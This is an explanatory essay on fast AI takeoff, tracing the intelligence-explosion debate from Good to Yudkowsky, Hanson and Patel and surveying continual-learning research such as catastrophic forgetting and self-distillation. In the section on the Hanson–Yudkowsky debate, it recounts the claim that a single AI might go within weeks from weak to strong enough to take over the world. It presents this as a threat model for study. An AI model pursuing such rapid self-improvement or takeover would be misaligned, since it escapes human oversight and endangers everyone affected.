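# Fast AI takeoff: continual learning, copied instances and the limits on growth

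## The argument from learning copies to fast takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how long that period would last and what would drive it. One recent argument relies on the fact that software can be copied. People can pass on a trade only by teaching it, which is slow and loses much of what the teacher knows, but a developer can copy a program that has learned the trade, and can perhaps merge what the copies learn afterwards. According to this argument, if AI systems come to learn from their work as people do, one system running as many copies would learn most of the world's jobs at about the same time. It would soon surpass the people who do those jobs now, and the economy would change as a result.

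### Weights, training and instances

These systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as text, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers the program multiplies by are its weights. A large model has billions of them, and they determine how it behaves.

Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers first do this on an enormous body of text, which they call pre-training. They then usually have the model attempt problems, such as coding tasks, and use the score of each attempt to adjust the weights, which is called reinforcement learning. During inference, which comes after training, the finished model takes in a request and produces output without changing its weights.

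An instance is one running copy of a model. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of instances at once, all with identical weights but each with its own task. The instances differ in what their context windows hold. A context window is the text and other input that an instance can take into account at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. An instance can adapt to what is in its window without any change to its weights (in-context learning), but the adaptation is lost when the window is cleared.

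In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a language model, passage by passage. Its early suggestions were bad. He rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result, and about four paragraphs in, its suggestions became good. By the end of the session, the model had lost this feel for his style. A system capable of continual learning would instead acquire lasting skills and knowledge from experience after deployment, without losing old ones.

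### Three things that people call fast takeoff

The most literal meaning of "fast takeoff" concerns time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Below, "fast takeoff" means one that takes about a year or less, which includes part of Bostrom's moderate category.

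Other writers have in mind a discontinuous jump, in which a system appears whose ability the earlier trend would have put years away, with no intermediate versions before it. This is separate from speed, because growth can be fast without such a jump. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) retells the start of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. It would die away if k was below 1 and compound if k was above 1. Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Over those 14 doublings, the level rose more than 16,000-fold, and the pen recording it traced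 a smooth climb throughout.

The same physics allows a much faster rise than this. About 0.6% of fission neutrons arrive with a delay, and Fermi's pile needed them to keep k above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same rise would have taken about a second and a half, still along a continuous curve. Yudkowsky uses the pile only to introduce compounding and explicitly draws no analogy with AI, but the arithmetic applies to any growth process. Continuous growth can still be too fast for anyone to react to, because the time available depends on the doubling time.

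Takeoff speed can also be defined by economic growth. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without a completed four-year doubling before it. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a sharp acceleration.

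A takeoff can be fast in one of these senses and not the other. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which firms can turn computers into workers by running emulations of scanned human brains. The world economy in that model doubles within months, although no machine in it is smarter than a person. Conversely, a laboratory could take a system from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks while measured economic output hardly changed.

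### Where the argument came from

The oldest version of the argument is about machines designing better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good. He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

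It does depend on a quantity that Good left out, namely how much better each generation of machines is than the one that designed it. Yudkowsky sets out the range with Fermi's k as a metaphor:

- With k below 1 there is a fizzle. Each further step in performance costs exponentially more computing, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one.
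- With k just above 1, AI adds its labour to a world economy that already compounds, and growth speeds up gradually, leaving people some chance to respond.
- With k well above 1, a system improves its own software or gets hold of more hardware without waiting for new chip factories, and the gains return within a short cycle.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts from late 2008, mainly about where that improvement would happen. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience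 the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen the right tools years before almost anyone and had a skilled team working on them, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Where competitors share standards and information leaks between them, they copy the best designs and no single project gets far ahead.

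Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change the brains that were doing the improving. Nor did farming, writing or science, which changed only what those brains worked on. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements, and he saw no reason to expect growth rates from human history to apply. In Hanson's summary of the claim, a single AI might go within weeks, largely by internal means, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson objected that the historical record did not justify giving so much weight to changes of this deeper kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but hardly caused it, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution.

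Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual takeoff, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This is right about the mechanism but misleading about the pace. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson guessed that after the next great transition the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month, so he was hardly a gradualist in Christiano's economic sense. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one system would pull away from everyone else or many parties would trade improvements and advance together.

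Yudkowsky, although he was on the side that expected a faster takeoff, doubted that numbers alone would achieve much. He wrote that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do the work of a hundred researchers over a hundred years, although both come to 10,000 years of labour. Similarly, four chimpanzee brains have about the volume of one human brain but do not add up to a human. Anyone who argues that many copies would lead to a fast takeoff has to answer this objection.

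The current argument relies on machines' ability to learn, rather than on their ability to design better machines, as Good's did. Patel wrote in June 2025 that people are useful because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, more than because of their raw intelligence. Language models at the time could not do this. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without having practised. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

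Patel's long-run view was much more dramatic, for the same reason. He argued that once models can learn on the job, firms across the economy will deploy them in different roles, and the copies, unlike human colleagues, can combine what they learn. One AI would be "basically learning how to do every single job in the world", and might quickly become a superintelligence in practice without any further advance in algorithms. He called this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

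In Patel's argument, takeoff can begin once a machine learns as well as an ordinary employee, whereas Good's required a machine that exceeded the cleverest human. The resulting superintelligence also differs from Good's in that its advantage at first is competence in every occupation at once. Whether that breadth would lead to deeper insight in any one occupation is a separate question. Patel's argument also uses the strongest part of Hanson's case, which is that progress may need thousands of small insights from a large community of users. If so, a model with copies in every trade might collect those insights by itself.

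Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once continual learning worked, but he did not expect it to arrive overnight. Because laboratories have strong incentives to release early, he thought a broken version would appear first and give plenty of warning. A smooth improvement in learning can still produce a sharp rise in value if employers have little use for a system that learns somewhat worse than a new hire but a great deal of use for one that learns equally well.

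In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November 2025, Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had reached a similar view in his own way. He said that a human being would not qualify as an artificial general intelligence in the usual sense of a finished mind that can do everything, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it as they go. He would build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, and deploy it to become a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error as part of the deployment. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, and that current methods would make some progress and then stall.

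In the same conversation, Patel supplied the step from there to a merged superintelligence. Sutskever accepted that such a learner would join the economy as a worker joins an organisation. Asked about an intelligence explosion, he replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts of it move at different rates. He also did not expect one company's model to learn every job. He argued that competition favours specialisation, because once a firm has spent heavily on becoming superb at litigation, others will prefer a different niche to repeating the effort. Patel replied that a company with an early enough lead could assign an instance to each occupation. Sutskever accepted the argument as valid but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. Neither offered evidence on this point, which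 is close to the one that Hanson and Yudkowsky had left open.

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case for fast takeoff needs the following claims.

1. AI systems will learn lastingly on the job.
2. Further learning keeps paying, well past the level of a competent human worker.
3. Copies can pool what they learn in one shared model or memory.
4. The available hardware allows very many copies to run at once.
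5. The copies work together well enough to act on what they have learned.
6. The gains feed back into AI research, or into the economy, fast enough to count as takeoff.

Suppose a developer places 10,000 instances as bookkeepers in 10,000 firms. In one month they gather 10,000 months of experience, or about 833 years. If they cannot retain what they learn, they lose it all when their context windows clear, and next month the firms have 10,000 beginners again. If they retain it but further experience soon stops improving their work, they level off as decent bookkeepers. If they do not pool what they learn, the developer has 10,000 bookkeepers who each know one firm, much like the human profession today.

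The remaining premises are about scale and consequences. To change the world economy, the developer would need many millions of instances working across every trade; ten thousand bookkeepers would only make a large accounting company. The instances would have to share work and knowledge, so that one planning a shipment could use what another had learned about customs rules, without errors and duplicated effort cancelling out the advantage. Their skills would also have to lead to better AI or new factories within about a year, which excellent bookkeeping does not do by itself.

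### Two routes

Some versions of the argument use only some of the six premises. Patel described two versions to Sutskever. In one, the AI becomes as good as the best humans at AI research and uses that ability to improve itself. In the other, copies of the AI learn every job in the economy and merge what they know, which doesn't require self-improvement.

The research route does not at first require lasting learning on the job (premise 1). A model whose weights never change after training may still write code, run experiments and find a better training method. The developer then uses that method to train a successor, so the improvement lasts even though the instance that found it retains nothing. Pooling is also optional at this stage, because results reach the next model through central training. The route still requires many instances, effective cooperation among them, and research that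 keeps yielding improvements, which is premise 2 in another form.

Two replies beneath Patel's essay make this point more strongly. One commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that an AI better than human programmers would speed up the search for new algorithms, and that this search would lead to flexible learning. In the scenario, developers retrain their model on new experience every week, and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces the repeated retraining.

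The other reply is by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who also expected full automation of AI research to come before AI matches the best human sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. He argued that AI developers can make up for inefficient learning by building large numbers of practice tasks and by training a model once and deploying it many times. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, he calculated, and developers would soon be running training runs of 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. An AI that needed as little data and computing as a person would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt cautiously inferred that AI will either go on needing more data than people do or need more computing to learn each lesson. If it needs much more computing, the rapid progress that Patel expects from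 learning copies could be a good deal slower.

Sutskever doubted a different part of the research route, the value of running many copies of one researcher. When Patel asked him about the common picture of a million Ilya Sutskevers producing ideas in a data centre, he expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently and copies of him might add little.

The deployment route cannot start without lasting learning, because nothing else in it improves the system. It also relies from the beginning on pooling what the instances learn. Cooperation matters less at first, since instances in separate firms can do separate jobs, as employees do. The work itself partly limits how fast the system can improve. If a bookkeeping instance finds out only at the annual audit whether its judgement was sound, it gets one such lesson a year. Running a million copies provides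 a million lessons but doesn't shorten the wait. Employers must also be willing to use the system, and governments must permit it; Sutskever expected growth to be faster in countries with friendlier rules.

Research by AI could make a system far more capable than humans inside one company before economic output rose anywhere. That would be a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense but not yet in Christiano's. Learning through deployment would instead affect hiring and output along the way, so outsiders could see it happening.

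## What continual learning is and how far AI systems have it

Learning through deployment can lead to a takeoff only if a system retains what it learns on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) proposes a test for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software. It counts an agent as learning continually if its experience updates the model's weights, saved material outside the model, or both. By this definition, an agent that writes useful notes and rereads them already learns continually. Patel doubts that anyone could learn a whole job that way. Several of his critics think notes might be enough when combined with longer context windows and ordinary retraining.

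### Context, notes and weights

The simplest way to carry experience forward is to leave it in the context window and make the window longer. An instance can then use all its earlier attempts and corrections the next time it tries. In Patel's saxophone example, each new pupil gets only notes on the last one's mistake. A long context window would be like letting one pupil stay, hear the wrong note and adjust. The instance improves during the session, but the improvement disappears when the session ends.

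A model can write notes on what went wrong, and a later instance can read them after the session ends. A search program can also pick relevant notes and documents out of a large store and paste them into the model's context window, which developers call retrieval. Notes work well for knowledge that someone can put into words, such as which client pays late, but badly for skills that people can't learn by reading, such as breath control on the saxophone.

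In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions even this. He argues that a model can take in far longer notes than a child can, and that its teacher can restart it in exactly the same state as often as necessary. He is also confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. Any instance could then use that program. This is a good answer for skills that someone can turn into code, but it helps less with skills that depend on a feel for a situation, such as noticing that a client is about to leave.

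If a developer updates the model's weights after an attempt, the next attempt starts from a slightly better model, which doesn't need to read notes or fill its context window with earlier attempts. This comes closest to how people learn an instrument. But the developer has to get a useful update from a few mistakes, without damaging the model's other abilities.

### Six months in a context window

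Patel gives a more ordinary example in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often find that a new employee is not worth the cost until about six months in. By then the employee knows how the organisation fits together, how to work with its people and systems, and what usually goes wrong.

Notes could pass on part of this, but whoever writes them has to guess what will matter later. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, which works once somebody has noticed that the reason needs keeping. A context window large enough for all six months would avoid the guesswork because it would leave nothing out.

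Patel estimates how much memory such a window would need, using Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its context window, the model stores intermediate results that it uses to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, these results take up about 320 kilobytes per token. The weights, at 16 bits each, total 1.12 trillion bits, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.075 bits of storage per training token, about 35 million times less than the model uses for each token in context.

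These figures measure storage, which is a poor guide to knowledge because much of the training text is repetitive and a model makes little use of most of what it stores about any one token in its window. But the ratio helps explain why the two kinds of memory behave so differently. An instance can act on a single correction in its window because it has the whole correction available. Training mainly retains what recurs, which takes far less space than storing every sentence, and leaves hardly any trace of most individual sentences.

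Suppose an employee in the six-month job works 1,000 hours and reads, hears and writes 10,000 tokens an hour, or 10 million tokens in total. At Llama's rate, those tokens would fill 3.2 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of the model itself, and every instance in a different job would need its own store. If the instance also watched a screen for those 1,000 hours, it would need about 320 terabytes, because Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens.

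Newer designs reduce the memory demands of long contexts. Patel mentions sparse attention, in which the model consults only part of what it has stored, and methods that compact the store, but he doubts that architecture is the main obstacle. He is more worried about whether models use a long context well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told him that performance may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel also thinks that discarding detail is part of learning. He writes that some people can recall random tables of numbers years later, and that this ability crippled their grasp of abstractions and metaphors. This analogy from a few unusual people supports his view less strongly than the memory demands do.

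### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating a model's weights after every session can cause catastrophic forgetting, a long-known problem in which training a neural network on something new wrecks what it learned before.

A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how new learning overwrites old learning. The network takes two numbers and outputs *a* times the first plus *b* times the second. With both weights at 1, it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second number is 0, *b* has no effect on the error, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* unchanged. The network's answer for (1, 1) is now 4 instead of 2. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would give the right answer for both inputs, and training on a mixture of the two examples would find those values.

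Real models have billions of weights and far more room for compromise, but they forget too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions required the model to use the fact, such as whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

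They then varied how they taught an early fact and the ten that followed it. Retention of the early fact depended almost entirely on how they taught the later ones. When they taught the later facts by repetition, accuracy on the early fact fell to 8 or 9%, however carefully they had taught it. When they used varied examples for the later facts, it stayed at 44 to 48%. For a system that learns on the job, this means that teaching a fact carefully does not protect it if later facts are taught by repetition.

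The model had often kept some trace of the fact. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before training. It typically kept 69% of the original increase in log probability. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to use information that is still in the weights, which could make it easier to repair.

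### On-policy self-distillation

Models learn quickly in context but don't retain what they learned. Training their weights makes learning last, but it is slow. Models lack a way to move what they learn in context into their weights, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which patients cannot form new long-term memories. On-policy self-distillation attempts this transfer by taking what a model can do with helpful material in its context and training the same model to do it without that material.

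1. A session leaves useful material in the context window, such as corrections, documents and worked answers. Call this material *c*.
2. The developer gives the model a task, *x*, without *c*. In this role the model is the student, and it writes an answer, *y*.
3. The developer runs the same model over the student's answer, this time with *c* in the window. In this role it is the teacher. It writes nothing itself. At each point in the student's answer, it supplies a probability for every possible next token.
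4. Training shifts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.
5. The developer repeats this with further tasks, and usually lets the teacher's weights follow the student's slowly.

The method is "on-policy" because the student trains on text that it has produced itself. If S is the probability that the student gives to an answer and T the probability that the teacher gives to it, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

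L = KL(S ‖ T) = E[ log S(y | x) − log T(y | x, c) ], with y drawn from S.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over the student's answers. The loss is zero when the student without the material behaves exactly as the teacher does with it.

Suppose a firm books conference fees under training, and somebody has told the bookkeeping instance so during the session. The student, which doesn't have the session in its window, gives "travel" a probability of 0.7 and "training" 0.3. The teacher, which does, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that token is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03, and it falls as the student's probability for "training" rises towards the teacher's. At tokens the correction doesn't affect, the student's and teacher's probabilities already agree, so there is little to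 change.

The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce text that someone else has written. Patel points out that naively applying it to a working session would teach the model to recite the transcript, and people don't get better at a job by memorising everything said there. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem but needs a way to score each attempt. Self-distillation needs no score and gives the model something to learn from at every token.

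In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They gave the teacher an expert's answer to each task and first checked that this made it a good teacher. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of examples by itself and all of them when given an expert's answer. Giving the model the answers also changed its behaviour only about half as much as fine-tuning it on them did. Although the theory favours the loss above, they got the best results from the reverse form, which weights each option by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

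They taught the model three skills separately and measured its older abilities as an average over six general tests. All figures are percentages.

| Skill | New skill: before | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Older abilities: before | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
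| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones under self-distillation but lost them under fine-tuning. They also taught it about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning, compared with 91% for a model given the right article. Self-distillation took about four times as long and two and a half times as much computation as fine-tuning.

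However, its teacher had unusually good material, because an expert had answered each question in advance, whereas a week at work produces unfinished tasks and unnoticed mistakes. In the test on disasters, when the researchers gave the teacher the article without the worked answer, the student's score fell from 89% to 75%, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. They list learning from noisy demonstrations and from users' conversations as future work. The method also depends on a model that already learns well in context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but it led by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion.

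### Longer sequences

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reported much worse results from SDPO, a closely related method in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on an attempt. The researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model make several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

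SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, it scored 56% in mathematics, against 45% for GRPO and 33% for the untrained model. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and it scored 10% in tool use, compared with 49% for the untrained model. Another version of SDPO, which mixed 5% of the student's weights into its teacher at every step, fell to near zero after the third subject and stayed there. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

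Training on a single subject also hurt performance in others. SDPO on mathematics lowered the model's score on logic puzzles from 82% to about 75%, while GRPO lowered it by less than a point. The damage was greatest in subjects moderately related to the training subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that these subjects are similar enough for the update to affect them but too different to benefit. A job consists mostly of tasks like these, which are related but not the same.

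Their explanation is that a model could become more successful at a task in many ways, and reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the one that changes its behaviour least. A teacher that has seen one particular solution also pulls the student towards that solution's wording and habits, which don't help it succeed. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher picks these habits up again and reinforces them. Updating the teacher only every ten steps repaired much of the damage. For the fast-moving teacher, it raised the average score after mathematics training from 65% to 72%, though training on mathematics alone is a much easier test than the four-subject sequence.

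The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues did not test Shenfeld's own method. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight methods, including a version of Shenfeld's. The researchers taught a Qwen model tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, and self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above the starting score on all three. Given monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, however, the distillation methods were slow to replace outdated facts, and reinforcement learning did better as long as its reward signal was reliable. Employees also have to replace outdated knowledge whenever a firm changes its suppliers or rules.

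On-policy self-distillation worked over a sequence of three skills, but a closely related method failed over four subjects. O'Neill and colleagues tested a longer sequence of much smaller lessons, twenty facts, and on-policy distillation retained only 27 to 31%. Distillation on teacher-written answers did worse, at 13%, and plain fine-tuning on varied examples did better, at 46%. Someone learning a job takes in hundreds of lessons over six months, and these results give little reason to think that present methods could handle that many.

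### Whether whole jobs need weight updates

Patel holds that what a model learns on the job has to end up in its weights, partly because an ever-growing context is expensive. He also argues that the current approach is wasteful, since by his estimate 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes on serving users and none of that work improves the model. Yet a company finds out what its customers need, and which mistakes its model makes at real work, only when the model is in use. For many skills, real use is also the only source of training data, because nobody can rehearse winning an election or building a business a thousand times in a data centre.

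The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes the opposite view in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but thinks the solution will lead to a new type of AI and that language models can keep progressing without it.

Mowshowitz accepts that nobody has solved continual learning but expects AI to have large effects anyway. He points out that a doctor in the United States trains for about a decade, and that many employees lose their employers money for years. Hardly any company had put comparable effort into fitting one model to one job with tools, curated examples and dedicated training runs. He thinks this effort would become worthwhile if general progress slowed. Developers would need to do it only once per job, since they can copy the result.

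The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, relies on frequent retraining as a stopgap. Greenblatt argued in his reply to Patel's first essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that on most useful tasks in mid-2025, models failed for other reasons, such as confusion, before a lack of learning held them back. The programmer Vitalik Buterin commented that such limits tend to hold until somebody finds a trick that removes them.

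Experiments can settle part of this dispute. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. The agents worked through 109 tasks across four settings, with related tasks in each, such as repairs to a single software project or queries to a single database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. An agent that kept nothing succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in the context window raised this to 49.4%, while updating the weights by GRPO instead raised it to 37.0%. SDPO, the self-distillation method that Wang and colleagues had tested, lowered it to 27.1%. Combining context with GRPO raised it to 51.6%.

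This favours Patel's critics, at least over short periods. Context alone accounted for most of the best result, and adding GRPO to that version helped in only about two-thirds of the runs. But the agents met between 21 and 44 tasks in each setting, which is closer to an employee's first week than to six months on the job. The best method for filling the context window also stopped adding attempts once it had used up its allowance, like an employee who learns for a while and then stops. GRPO and context did about equally well on the database, which had the most tasks.

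The agents that could see past attempts also became careless. They looked fewer things up and finished sooner, which was mostly an improvement, but on the database task they increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. Adding GRPO, which updates the weights, restored the checking, and the agents still reused what they knew of the setting. Here the weight updates improved how the agents used their context, a more modest role than the one Patel has in mind.

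Elaborate memory systems have not clearly improved on plain context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on realistic sequences of tasks and found that keeping past experience in the context window worked better than using software designed to manage memory. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. However, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found on one adversarial task that weight updates carried over better to new cases than in-context learning did, and led to less forgetting.

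Notes can remain useful after a model is replaced, whereas an update to the old model's weights would not fit the new one. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights learned from feedback from their ordinary work, and their notes still helped when the researchers gave them to a different model. A company that replaces its model every few months could therefore keep its notes.

### What companies have shipped and claimed

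At least one widely used product does update its weights from use. Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Patel puts its traffic at more than 400 million requests a day. The model learns little from each request, but they all train the same narrow skill, and the volume makes up for the small gains. When he wrote, Patel had not seen a deployed model learn different things for different users, which it would have to do to learn a particular job. That would also require running separate weights for each customer, at extra cost.

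AI lab leaders have publicly disagreed about how hard the remaining problems will be. Sutskever shares Patel's doubts, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" for a more hopeful view. Patel also mentions a "dreaming" feature in leaked source code for Claude Code, but guesses that it has the model write notes to itself without changing its weights.

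Some newer companies are trying to get models to learn by updating their weights. Engram, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train a team's knowledge into a model so that it knows the company as an employee of several years would. Oak Lab, whose founders include the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". These are founders' ambitions published on an investment firm's website, so they show where money is going more than what works.

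Patel thinks that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down at the end. If the verdict is good, the developer would distil what the instance learned into the base model, perhaps by self-distillation. But a single thumbs up covers every decision of the week, so the developer would distil the bad ones along with the good. Patel also raises a possibility he considers much more speculative, that the model could build simulations of its work and practise in them.

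Companies also have a practical reason to leave a released model alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that by the time customers rely on a model, it has test results, safety reviews and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Changing the weights puts all of that in doubt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers cannot easily edit or delete a piece of knowledge once it is in the weights. If an instance picks up a bad habit through its notes, somebody can find the note and remove it, but if the habit comes from a weight update, the developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose everything else it has learned since.

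## Whether continued training brings diminishing returns

The argument that copies of an AI that keep learning could cause a fast takeoff also assumes that further learning remains worthwhile well beyond the level of a decent bookkeeper. Returns diminish when each extra unit of an input, such as computing or data, adds less than the unit before it. Whether they diminish in AI training depends on what one measures.

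### Accuracy, task length and value

Suppose a job consists of many steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. The length of job the agent can finish grows by a larger amount with each improvement, even though its scores on a test of single steps rise by less than a point in total and seem to be levelling off.

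Value to an employer changes in another way. The agent finishes a 100-step job 37%, 61% and 90% of the time at the three levels of accuracy. A firm that has to check everything might pay little for the lower two levels and a great deal for the highest. Further gains in accuracy then add little on 100-step jobs, although they make longer jobs practical.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with a sixtyfold rise.

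The choice of measure can determine whether a regular trend appears. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two computer games with increasing amounts of computing. The average reward was hard to extrapolate, because a game's points don't track learning evenly. The researchers then treated each test level as a match between two agents, won by the higher scorer, and rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess. Each tenfold increase in computing added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about four matches in five against the agent with a tenth of the computing. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes ten times as much computing as the last.

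### The Chinchilla formula

In pre-training, the standard measure is loss. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built on its lessons:

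L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data.

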